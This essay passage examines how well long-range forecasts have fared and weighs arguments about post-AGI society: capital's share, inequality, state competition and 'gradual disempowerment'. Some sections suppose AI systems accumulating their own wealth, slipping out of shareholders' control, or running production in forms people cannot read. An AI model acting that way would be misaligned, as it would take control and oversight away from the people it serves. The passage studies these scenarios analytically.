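| Method | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
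|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the true overall frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Predicting that nothing will change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The forecasters beat the method in the third row, even though it had the advantage of using the rate at which borders changed over the next 25 years, which nobody knew in 1997. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 72 per cent chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. Specialising didn't help with borders. The specialists gave an average of 37 per cent to the changes that happened and 14 per cent to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 41 and 14 per cent.

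They did this at roughly one country a minute, which is impressive. But the study is small, and Tetlock chose questions that people had a reasonable chance of getting right. He left out events that almost never happen and those nobody could hope to predict, such as who will be president in 25 years. The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and two of them count twice because he asked about them in both years. The specialists' advantage remained when the researchers looked only at the hard cases, and when they counted Iran as having built a bomb. Even so, they warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from such data.

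Tetlock and colleagues find it more plausible that expertise helped with bombs and not with borders because people understand the engineering needed to build a bomb much better than the politics that moves a border. If so, the result is mildly encouraging for attempts to reason about a post-AGI society from physical or technical limits, but discouraging for attempts to describe its politics. However, two topics are not many to generalise from.

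A ministry could also apply the study's findings by averaging the forecasts of a group. The average was more accurate than most members' own forecasts, and the improvement was largest for 25-year forecasts.

### The same predictions, graded twice

Holden Karnofsky worked with Arb Research to find out how well people in the past had predicted strange technologies. Arb scored the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they had thought hard about the future but were not famous merely for having been right about it. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reported that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky concluded that the record of futurists looked fine. He added that far more work has gone into forecasts of transformative AI, including surveys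 of hundreds of researchers and training in how to judge probabilities.

The software engineer Dan Luu came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. He graded well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and judged most of them to be right about a tenth of the time or less. Kurzweil had graded 147 of his own predictions and declared 86 per cent correct. Luu also objected to more generous gradings by others, including Arb's.

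The gap comes partly from whom they graded, since some of Luu's futurists had made their names with bold predictions. But scoring rules alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose a writer made 100 predictions, of which 20 came true, 20 came close (the right invention in the wrong decade, say), 30 were too vague to judge and 30 were wrong.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count near misses as right and drop the vague ones | 40 out of 70, or 57% |
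| Count only those that came true, out of all 100 | 20 out of 100, or 20% |
| As above, but drop ten true ones that were obvious when he made them | 10 out of 90, or 11% |

Asimov's predictions show how much grading a forecast can depend on the grader's judgment. In 1964 he wrote in *The New York Times* that the world of 2014 would have 6.5 billion people; it had about 7.3 billion. He also said that robots would exist by then but would be "neither common nor very good". That seems about right, but the description is vague enough to fit a wide range of robots.

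Generous and strict grading suit different purposes. A forecast that names the right invention but gets the decade wrong is still useful to someone looking for possibilities to prepare for, so a generous score is fair for that purpose. The same score would mislead an official who has to decide what to build by a certain year. Since the writers seldom gave probabilities, we can't use either score to judge whether they were overconfident.

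The few people in Luu's review with good records tended to know a particular field well, a point on which Luu's findings and Tetlock's agree. Nobody yet knows a post-AGI society well, so a forecaster has to hope that knowledge of a narrower field, such as labour markets or chip manufacturing, will still apply.

### Scored forecasts about AI

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked. *AI 2027* is a detailed story about a race to superintelligence, and in February 2026 its team graded the part set in 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been very roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the story, and thought that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that rate, the crisis that the story places in October 2027, thirty months after publication, would come after about forty-six months, in early 2029. The team was grading its own work, but it had made claims specific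 enough to grade, which few of the forecasters in Muehlhauser's search had done.

Other forecasters have expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In an earlier tournament, which the institute held in 2022, experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. Systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

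That is not a good reason to trust whoever was most worried about AI in 2022. The institute found no relation between people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved, which covered three years, and their estimates of risk over the next eighty. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay about the early results of a forecasting tournament, suggests that the tournament's long-range answers are more like opinion polls than forecasts, because so many intermediate events could change the result. Tetlock's nuclear specialists show that this isn't true of every long-range question, but it may well be true of questions about AI, where opinion has been very unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys held a year apart. AI improved in that year, but not by nearly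 enough to justify a 48-year shift, so the earlier answer cannot have had much evidence behind it.

All these scores are for capabilities and near-term events, such as test results and company revenues. Nobody could have scored a forecast about a society with AGI, since there has never been one. Scored forecasts about society more generally are about whether a familiar thing will change. Examples include Tetlock's border questions and, in his earlier project, questions about whether a governing party would keep its majority. I know of no case in which forecasters gave probabilities for an institution that did not yet exist and somebody checked those forecasts decades later.

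The closest thing may be a 1930 essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes, which predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high and people would work about fifteen hours a week. Living standards have risen that much in Britain and America, but most full-time employees still work more than twice those hours. Asimov made a similar mistake in 1964. He expected that by 2014 machines would do nearly every routine job better than people could, that humanity would have become "largely a race of machine tenders", and that the enforced leisure would make people wretched. Muehlhauser's complaint about anecdotes applies to these two examples, but they do suggest that a good forecast of what machines can produce is not enough to predict how people will live.

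### Whether a probability of catastrophe means anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience over forecasting. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a government should not act on an estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity unless the forecaster can justify it to people who disagree. They say there are only three ways to justify such an estimate.

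An inductive estimate comes from counting similar cases. An insurer can price a young man's car insurance because thousands of other young men have driven. Human extinction through AI has no such set of cases, and extinct animals and earlier technologies are not similar enough to count. A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit and the laws of motion to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth, but nobody has such laws for AI. That leaves subjective probability, or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some people's judgement deserves trust because of their record, but deny that anyone can have a record on events this rare.

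If 100 possible disasters each have a true chance of 0.1 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who gave each one the correct probability would have an average Brier score of 0.000001, and one who overstated every risk tenfold would have 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and in a normal tournament the difference would be too small to notice among the scores for other questions, even though a tenfold difference in the chance of extinction would matter enormously to a government.

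Tetlock and colleagues found the same problem with nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13 per cent. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war by 2007, and nobody can tell from a single run of history which group had judged the danger correctly. Even if the true risk had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of getting through the 25 years without a war would have been about 28 per cent.

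One could reply, much as Scott Alexander did to Cowen, that a low estimate is as hard to justify as a high one. A minister who decides to do nothing about AI is treating the risk as small, and she has no set of similar cases to base that estimate on either. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments normally need a better justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. How convincing this answer is depends on how much harm the restriction would do and whether anyone could undo the damage from leaving people alone.

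Defenders of subjective probability also point out that good judgement seems to carry over between subjects. Tetlock's nuclear specialists had very few past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate a probability, but they did better than the generalists and much better than a rule that predicted no change. Narayanan and Kapoor's three-way division therefore looks too strict for moderately rare events. It holds up better for extinction. Unlike people forecasting extinction, the specialists could study countries that had already built a bomb, and researchers could score their forecasts because some of the events happened.

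Their argument also concerns only numerical forecasts of a single unprecedented event, so it does not apply to conditional results such as Korinek and Suh's. It would apply to somebody who gave full automation a 70 per cent chance and then used that figure to choose a pension system.

### Disagreements about technology in general

If the records cannot settle who is right, people's confidence must come from something else. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argues that it comes mostly from their beliefs about history. The paper divides writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect it to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the change is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it likely. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast the distant future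 but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini identify three questions on which the camps disagree, and say that no experiment can settle any of them. The first is whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent, and whether we could tell. The second is how much history a forecaster should use. Kurzweil starts his trend at the Big Bang, while most economists use decades. The third is whether innovation will speed up, stay at its present pace or slow down.

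Kurzweil's long argument with Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data he used, shows why the last question is hard to settle with evidence. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he thinks a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks that progress as a whole will level off too. The two curves look almost the same at the start. If something begins at 1 per cent of its eventual ceiling, then after four doubling periods an exponential curve has reached 16 per cent and a curve that levels off has reached 14 per cent. After seven, they are at 128 and 56 per cent. Slightly noisy data from the first four periods could fit either curve.

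Both approaches have produced failed forecasts. The historian Henry Adams, who had extrapolated from the growth of coal output, wrote in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

Economists have tried to make the question more precise by asking whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a country would have to double its research effort over the same period to keep progress steady. Skeptics take this as a sign that growth will slow. A transformationalist can accept the estimate but reply that the past is a poor guide here, because AI would multiply research effort far faster than that.

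Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden of argument, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. This seems too harsh on people who only expect AGI. A machine could do most paid work whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent, and building one might take a few more years of progress, not endless exponential growth. The burden is heavier for anyone who also predicts what AGI will do to families, firms and states, because those effects depend on how societies absorb new technology, and predictions about that rest mostly on historical assumptions.

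Their diagnosis also affects whose track record is relevant. Expert surveys may partly reflect who chose to answer. In the surveys Bostrom relied on, about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run. Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate, and they blame universities for having treated the subject as beneath them. There is no evidence that historians would forecast better, but they might notice when a computer scientist's forecast depends on a theory of history.

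### What the record can show about a world without precedent

The record is evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee anything beyond five or ten years. This is consistent with Popper's argument about unpredictable discoveries, because knowing which countries wanted a bomb in 1997 didn't depend on new discoveries in physics. The record gives equal reason to doubt confident descriptions of political life a generation from now. Specialists did no better than educated outsiders at forecasting borders, even though scholars have studied them for centuries.

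How well these results apply to a world with AGI depends partly on how fast that world changes. Tetlock and colleagues extended their results beyond 25 years by fitting a curve, on which forecasts about borders become no better than chance after a little over fifty years. The curve was fitted to only three points, so this is a rough illustration at best. If AGI brought ten years of ordinary change every year, the same loss of accuracy would take about five years. Forecasts that depend on physical limits, such as the speed of light, should hold up better because faster social change would not alter those limits.

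The record probably also overstates forecasters' accuracy, because researchers can score a forecast only if its terms still mean something when it comes due. A question from 1985 about the Soviet Union's share of world trade in 2010 has no answer, and most studies would drop it instead of counting it as a failure. Muehlhauser gives the much milder example of a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. Checking it took some guesswork, because the two sources disagreed and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts about wages, pensions and elections after AGI may also become impossible to score, and no existing score measures how often that happens to forecasts.

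## Whether claims about post-AGI society can be tested before the event

Nobody can yet check a forecast about post-AGI society against what happens, but some mistakes can be found before then. A conclusion may not follow from its premises, or a premise may conflict with data economists already collect. Two arguments have attracted enough criticism to show whether people find such mistakes and change their minds. One is that owning capital will matter more after AGI than it does today. The other is that people will lose influence once states and firms no longer need them.

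### Why owning capital might matter more

In *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* (2024), the blogger L Rudolf L argued that money will still matter after AGI. Rich people often struggle to turn money into results, because talented workers are scarce, hard to recognise and sometimes unwilling to work for money. Once AI can do the work, anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of the best researcher. Everyone else loses their wages and the chance to rise by starting a company. Rudolf concluded that people who owned capital when AGI arrived would keep their lead, perhaps permanently.

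Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel published a more exact version in *Capital in the 22nd Century* at the end of 2025. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war intervenes. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

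Their argument depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about σ per cent more machinery per worker. When σ is constant,

capital's income ÷ labour's income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose capital earns 40 per cent of all income and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 6 per cent, because a third hammer is little use to somebody with two hands. If σ is 2, the share rises to 68 per cent, and a thousandfold increase would take it to about 95 per cent.

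Trammell and Patel accept that σ has been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust for the United States. But they claim that AI will push σ above 1 by removing the need for human hands, so the historical estimates neither confirm nor refute their claim.

Trammell and Patel also changed Rudolf's conclusion. In his version, everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so fortunes grow at the same rate and their ranking stays the same. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because the rich save more and can invest in private firms that are closed to small investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. The richest 1 per cent of American households already own 54 per cent of public shares, while the poorest half own 1 per cent.

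This would make today's rich, or their heirs, the owners of the future only if people still own the machines, the law still protects their property, and governments don't take much of it. Most of the critics attacked these premises.

### What the critics attacked

The main exception is the economist Brian Albrecht. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but objects that Trammell and Patel jump from there to a share of 100 per cent. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, the share can reach 100 per cent only if capital keeps growing without limit, and people will keep adding to it only while the return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, a new machine that costs $100 must bring in more than $33 a year, however many machines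 already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital earning 70 or 80 per cent of income.

Albrecht is right that a rising share need not approach 100 per cent. But his 30 per cent is less of an obstacle than it looks, because much of it is obsolescence. A machine becomes obsolete when a better one appears, and the better one adds to output.

He also found a tension in Trammell and Patel's recommendation of a steep global tax on capital. If capital accumulates as readily as they say, savers will respond to the tax by building less of it, which will lower wages during the decades when people still work. A global agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad but not from consuming it.

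The AI researcher Beren (2024) had disputed a different premise months before Rudolf wrote, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He pointed to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled the politics of pre-industrial Europe but still lost its dominance within one or two centuries of industrialisation. The new wealth came from factories and railways, often built by newcomers who reinvested their own profits, and landowners could not easily buy a share of everything that was growing. Such losses compound, so owners who kept 99 per cent of their share of the economy in each round of growth would have 37 per cent of it left after a hundred rounds, and owners who kept half would have less than 1 per cent left after seven.

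This is good evidence that the owners may change, but weaker evidence that people will stop being the owners, because the industrialists who overtook the dukes were people too. For people to stop being the owners, AI systems would have to build up their own wealth, or at least control wealth that people own only on paper. Beren expects both. He thinks some gains will leak to independent AI agents whose investors cannot tell what they are worth, and that shareholders already have little control over managers who know more than they do. Trammell and Patel assume the opposite. They write that fortunes will change hands less often once the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". They and Beren disagree about whether AI entrepreneurs will be owned or will own wealth themselves, and economic theory can't settle that.

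The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, listed premises that Trammell and Patel had left unstated, including that humanity survives, that people invest sensibly in a world where AI outthinks them, and that the law protects property on any scale, up to whole galaxies. He granted that the conclusion follows from these premises ("Very, very obviously yes"), but he doesn't believe them. He expects AI systems to end up with nearly everything if the law lets them own things, and to find it hard to trade if it doesn't.

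Scott Alexander replied to Rudolf in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* with eight reasons for doubt. He thought the most likely was that governments would step in, because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth might not tolerate immortal, idle ones. Others involved artificial wombs, colony ships and virtual worlds, and he called them "weird unprovable sci-fi scenarios". The eight reasons make the future Rudolf describes look less inevitable. But Rudolf could have replied with as many scenarios of his own, and a list of other things that might happen doesn't identify a mistake in his argument.

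### What was conceded

Trammell and Patel revised their essay several times in January 2026. They corrected their Gini coefficient for American wealth inequality from 0.83 to 0.75, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1. After the economist Tom Holden pressed them, they accepted that a tax on consumption could equalise what people have left to spend, so that redistributing capital is essential only for those who also care about wealth itself or the power it brings. They also clarified that "full automation" meant production would not need human work, though people might still have jobs and wages might even be very high.

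Trammell went further in 2026, when Patel interviewed him and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind. He expected that machines would one day make some goods with no human work anywhere in the supply chain, but called the effect on capital's overall share "ambiguous". People might tire of machine-made goods faster than those goods multiplied, and spend most of their money on work they want a person to do, such as ballet dancing. He considered this the less likely outcome. A medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but inventors kept coming up with other things to buy.

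| Critic | Premise attacked | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Albrecht | Capital will replace labour so completely that labour's share vanishes | He grants that capital's share may rise a long way; Trammell and Patel now say that wages may stay high |
| Beren | Today's owners will keep their share | Trammell and Patel accept that new firms create new fortunes today, but expect this to fade |
| Zvi | People will own the capital and the law will protect them | He grants that the conclusion follows if this is true; neither side has moved on whether it is |
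| Astral Codex Ten | Governments will not redistribute | Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, apart from the problem of capital moving abroad |

Criticism improved the economic premises, and the dispute about them now depends on measurable quantities. The argument about who will own and govern has progressed much less.

Part of the disagreement is about values rather than predictions, so no observation will settle it. Zvi would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth even if others owned galaxies, but Patel finds such inequality hard to justify. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agreed with nearly all of Beren's main points but did not think a peaceful loss of human power would necessarily be bad.

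### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people wherever AI is cheaper or better. As this happens, a strike, boycott or protest does less damage, and institutions have less reason to look after the people who might organise one. The changes reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby for favourable laws, and governments that depend on those companies for taxes have reason to agree.

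Firms might stop employing people even where wages are low. In the interview, Patel suggested that firms would organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. Including a human in the process would slow it down and might spoil the product.

Trammell and Patel reject the claim that political power must follow economic power. They argue that people can hold power because they can destroy things as well as because they are needed to make them, and that AI may spread destructive abilities, such as designing a virus, very widely. With some imagination, a society might find a safer way to keep power shared, much as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym.

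Kulveit replied under their essay that biological weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A state that feared its citizens might release viruses would also have a reason to want fewer citizens or to control them more closely. He added that a state depends on people because they do its thinking, staff its army and police, and can revolt or vote out its leaders. He expects all these forms of dependence to weaken at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls.

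Kulveit's answer defeats the virus example but doesn't show that people would have no leverage left. Elections, for instance, might keep working for a long time if officials and AI systems obey the results. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and largely ignore them, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That counts against the claim that a government always stops listening to its people once it no longer needs their taxes. It is much weaker evidence about a government that no longer needs their work, their obedience as soldiers or their judgement as officials, because Norway needs all three.

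### MacInnes, Patell and the number of competitors

On 14 July 2025 Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop on what kind of civilisation might be stable after AGI. Participants disagreed directly over whether states can treat people well without putting themselves at a disadvantage, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes with Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, argues that competition over technology sometimes pushes states to reduce protections for their own citizens. States that compete for survival tend to adopt whatever internal arrangements make them strong, and a new technology can change which arrangements those are. Educated, prosperous citizens made states strong in the industrial age. If strength comes from data centres instead after AGI, a state that spends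 heavily on its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't.

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, answered with evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies survive when successful ones spread. He argued that under some conditions, such as when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both preserve their citizens' welfare.

Both arguments can be right, because they make different assumptions about the competition. MacInnes's argument applies where one competitor can gain a lasting advantage by cutting welfare and the others must copy it or lose. Patell's requires conditions in which cutting welfare brings no advantage, the clearest being that there are only two competitors.

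A simple illustration, which is not Patell's model, suggests why the number of states might matter. Suppose each state has a 2 per cent chance every year of abandoning its citizens to get ahead. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 4 per cent with two states and about 33 per cent with twenty. Two rivals can also watch each other closely and threaten to respond in kind, whereas among many states each may hope that another will take on the burden of punishing a cheat.

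AI companies, smaller states and perhaps AI systems themselves could count as competitors alongside the United States and China, so the contest may have more than two players. It may also have one equilibrium that preserves welfare and another that doesn't. Patell's result refutes the claim that competition must always erode welfare, but predicting whether it will do so in practice would require knowing how many actors can compete seriously, how much strength a state gains by neglecting its people, and how quickly its rivals would notice.

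### Can goodness compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the same worry more generally in his talk "Can Goodness Compete?". He imagined "locusts", agents that use every resource they can get to make more of themselves as fast as possible. Anyone who uses resources for art, leisure or kindness has less left for growth. If locusts and a group with better values start at the same size, and the locusts grow by 10 per cent a year while the other group grows by 9 per cent, the group with better values has 29 per cent of their combined total after a century and about 1 per cent after five centuries.

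Trammell used similar reasoning in the interview. Some people eventually gain little from more machines or computing power, while others keep gaining. Those who keep gaining will save more, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth and their tastes will determine what the economy produces.

However, this arithmetic assumes that the competition continues and that the good group must use some of its resources on what it values while competing. Patient people could instead reinvest everything for a thousand years and then use it for whatever they value. The difference in growth rates also stops mattering once someone has claimed all the available matter and energy, provided that owners need fewer resources to defend their holdings than others need to take them. A government could also limit how fast anyone may replicate, at the risk of becoming the permanent regime that people fear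 from lock-in. Carlsmith's question therefore helps identify what a hopeful account must include. Anyone who predicts that kind societies will flourish beside ruthless ones has to explain which of these conditions would protect them.

### Duvenaud's verdict, and what followed

Duvenaud had a mixed opinion of his own workshop. He thought historical parallels had helped, and that the main forces that will shape the world are "not a total mystery", even though it will change enormously. But he wished the organisers had pushed speakers to state more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He also thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. He worried that a calm academic workshop might give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

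Judging by the summaries, the complaint about precision is fair. "Competition sometimes erodes welfare" and "under certain conditions it does not" are both true of almost any world. Duvenaud's remark about trajectories is harder to assess. He helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and sees a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100, so he may set a high bar for plausibility. Still, the people in the room had good reason to offer a better account if they had one.

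The next workshop, planned for December 2025 in San Diego, widened the subject to culture, economics and governance. The announced speakers included Beren, Anton Korinek (provisionally) and Deger Turan of the forecasting platform Metaculus. The list included people who disagree about capital and people who know how to write questions that can be scored, but it is not evidence that anyone met Duvenaud's challenge.

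In August 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays about how good the future would be if humanity survives. William MacAskill wrote most of them, some with Fin Moorhouse. He gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but the future that follows achieves only 10 per cent of the best possible value. Making survival certain would then add 2 points out of 100 (0.2 × 0.1), whereas making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 (0.8 × 0.9), 36 times as much.

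MacAskill and Moorhouse think few possible futures would be near-perfect, because one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds, could remove most of a future's value. They doubt that most people would come to share the right values unprompted. They are more hopeful that groups with different values could trade, each getting most of what it cares about, unless some groups gain by making threats. MacAskill suggests aiming for a "viatopia", a state from which people could still reach many good futures, instead of choosing one now.

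*Better Futures* makes it easier to see what a hopeful trajectory would have to explain, but it doesn't supply the trajectory that Duvenaud was asking for. A viatopia needs people to keep their influence while they deliberate, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that they would. Trade protects only people who have something to offer or a government that enforces their rights. The 10 per cent in the example also can't be tested, since nobody can measure how good the best possible future would be.

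### Checking whether a claim is consistent

The easiest test is whether a claim is consistent with itself and with its author's other beliefs. This test revealed the conflict between explosive capital growth and a painless capital tax, and Zvi used it to identify premises that Trammell and Patel had not stated.

Economists can also start from a predicted outcome and work out what would have to be true for it to happen. Imas did this with a widely read scenario by Citrini, in which office workers lose their jobs to AI, they stop spending and the economy shrinks. For the economy to shrink, the owners of the machines would have to have no wish to buy anything more, and they would also have to stop investing their gains. The second condition seems implausible, because data centres would have become so productive that someone would probably want to build more. This test doesn't rule out mass unemployment,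 but it makes long-run economic decline look much less likely.

Consistency can't show which of several coherent stories will come true. Rudolf's frozen hierarchy, Beren's AI-owned economy and Alexander's tax-and-redistribute democracy are all consistent, given their premises. Consistency is also easier to check in a model than in prose, because anyone building a model has to specify what depends on what. Imas admitted that nobody in the interview had a model that included politics, which helps to explain why the debate about σ has progressed but the one about property rights hasn't.

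### Looking for something similar in the past

A historical parallel can refute a claim that something always or never happens, and reveal a mechanism that the claim left out. Imas described how David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, came to fear around 1820 that machines would put people out of work. Machines did take over most of the jobs he had in mind. He missed that cheaper goods would leave people with money to spend on other things, which other people would have to provide. In 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was higher than at any time except around 2000.

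But the prediction depends on which historical parallel people choose. Beren's example of the aristocrats suggests that owners will lose, Ricardo's mistake suggests that workers will cope, and the case of horses, whose work engines took over for good, suggests a gloomier outcome. American telephone operators fall in between, since automation took about twenty years to replace them and many ended up in worse-paid work. To decide which case is relevant, we have to ask why it turned out as it did. Former weavers and operators could still do things that no machine could do. No historical case can show whether people will still have such abilities after AGI. If they don't, the recovery of weavers and operators is weak evidence that workers will recover again.

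### Watching for early signs

Early indicators come closest to a real test, because their results can surprise everybody. The most useful indicator in the capital dispute is the share of a product's price that goes to capital along its whole supply chain, including the production of the machines used to make it. Trammell puts this share at about 50 per cent for American computers and electronics and says it has been very stable. A rise towards 100 per cent would show that machines had begun to produce goods with hardly any human help. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* includes Trammell's discussion of how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself.

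A guest in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* uses similar data, input-output tables that record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate that an economy could double roughly every year if labour were free. The estimate uses measured quantities and other researchers can check it, but the tables describe an economy shaped by the cost of labour.

Other measurements would test the hope that people will keep paying for each other's work. Imas and colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the print was one of 500, bids for the human-made version dropped sharply, while bids for the AI version stayed about the same. This suggests people were paying for a connection with the artist, but the experiment tested only one kind of product, and none of the bidders had grown up with AI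 artists. Imas wants far more data like this, such as what patients would pay to hear a diagnosis from a human doctor.

An indicator usually tests a premise rather than the whole conclusion. A rising capital share in electronics would support Trammell and Patel on substitution, but it would not test Beren's claim that AI systems will end up as the owners. Testing that claim would require tracking whether any country lets an AI system hold property and how often shareholders overrule firms that AI systems run. An indicator can also mislead, as wages would in Korinek and Suh's model, where they rise for years before they collapse.

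*Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to test in this way, because it predicts many small changes and almost any loss of public influence would seem to fit. A sharper version would say that if a government replaces more of its officials, soldiers or taxpayers with AI than similar governments do, its policies will follow public opinion less closely than theirs within, say, ten years. Political scientists already compare policy with opinion polls, so they could check this as the replacements happen. If they found no difference, Kulveit and Duvenaud would have to explain why. By the time they found a large difference, citizens of the first countries to automate would already have lost some of their power to act on the finding.
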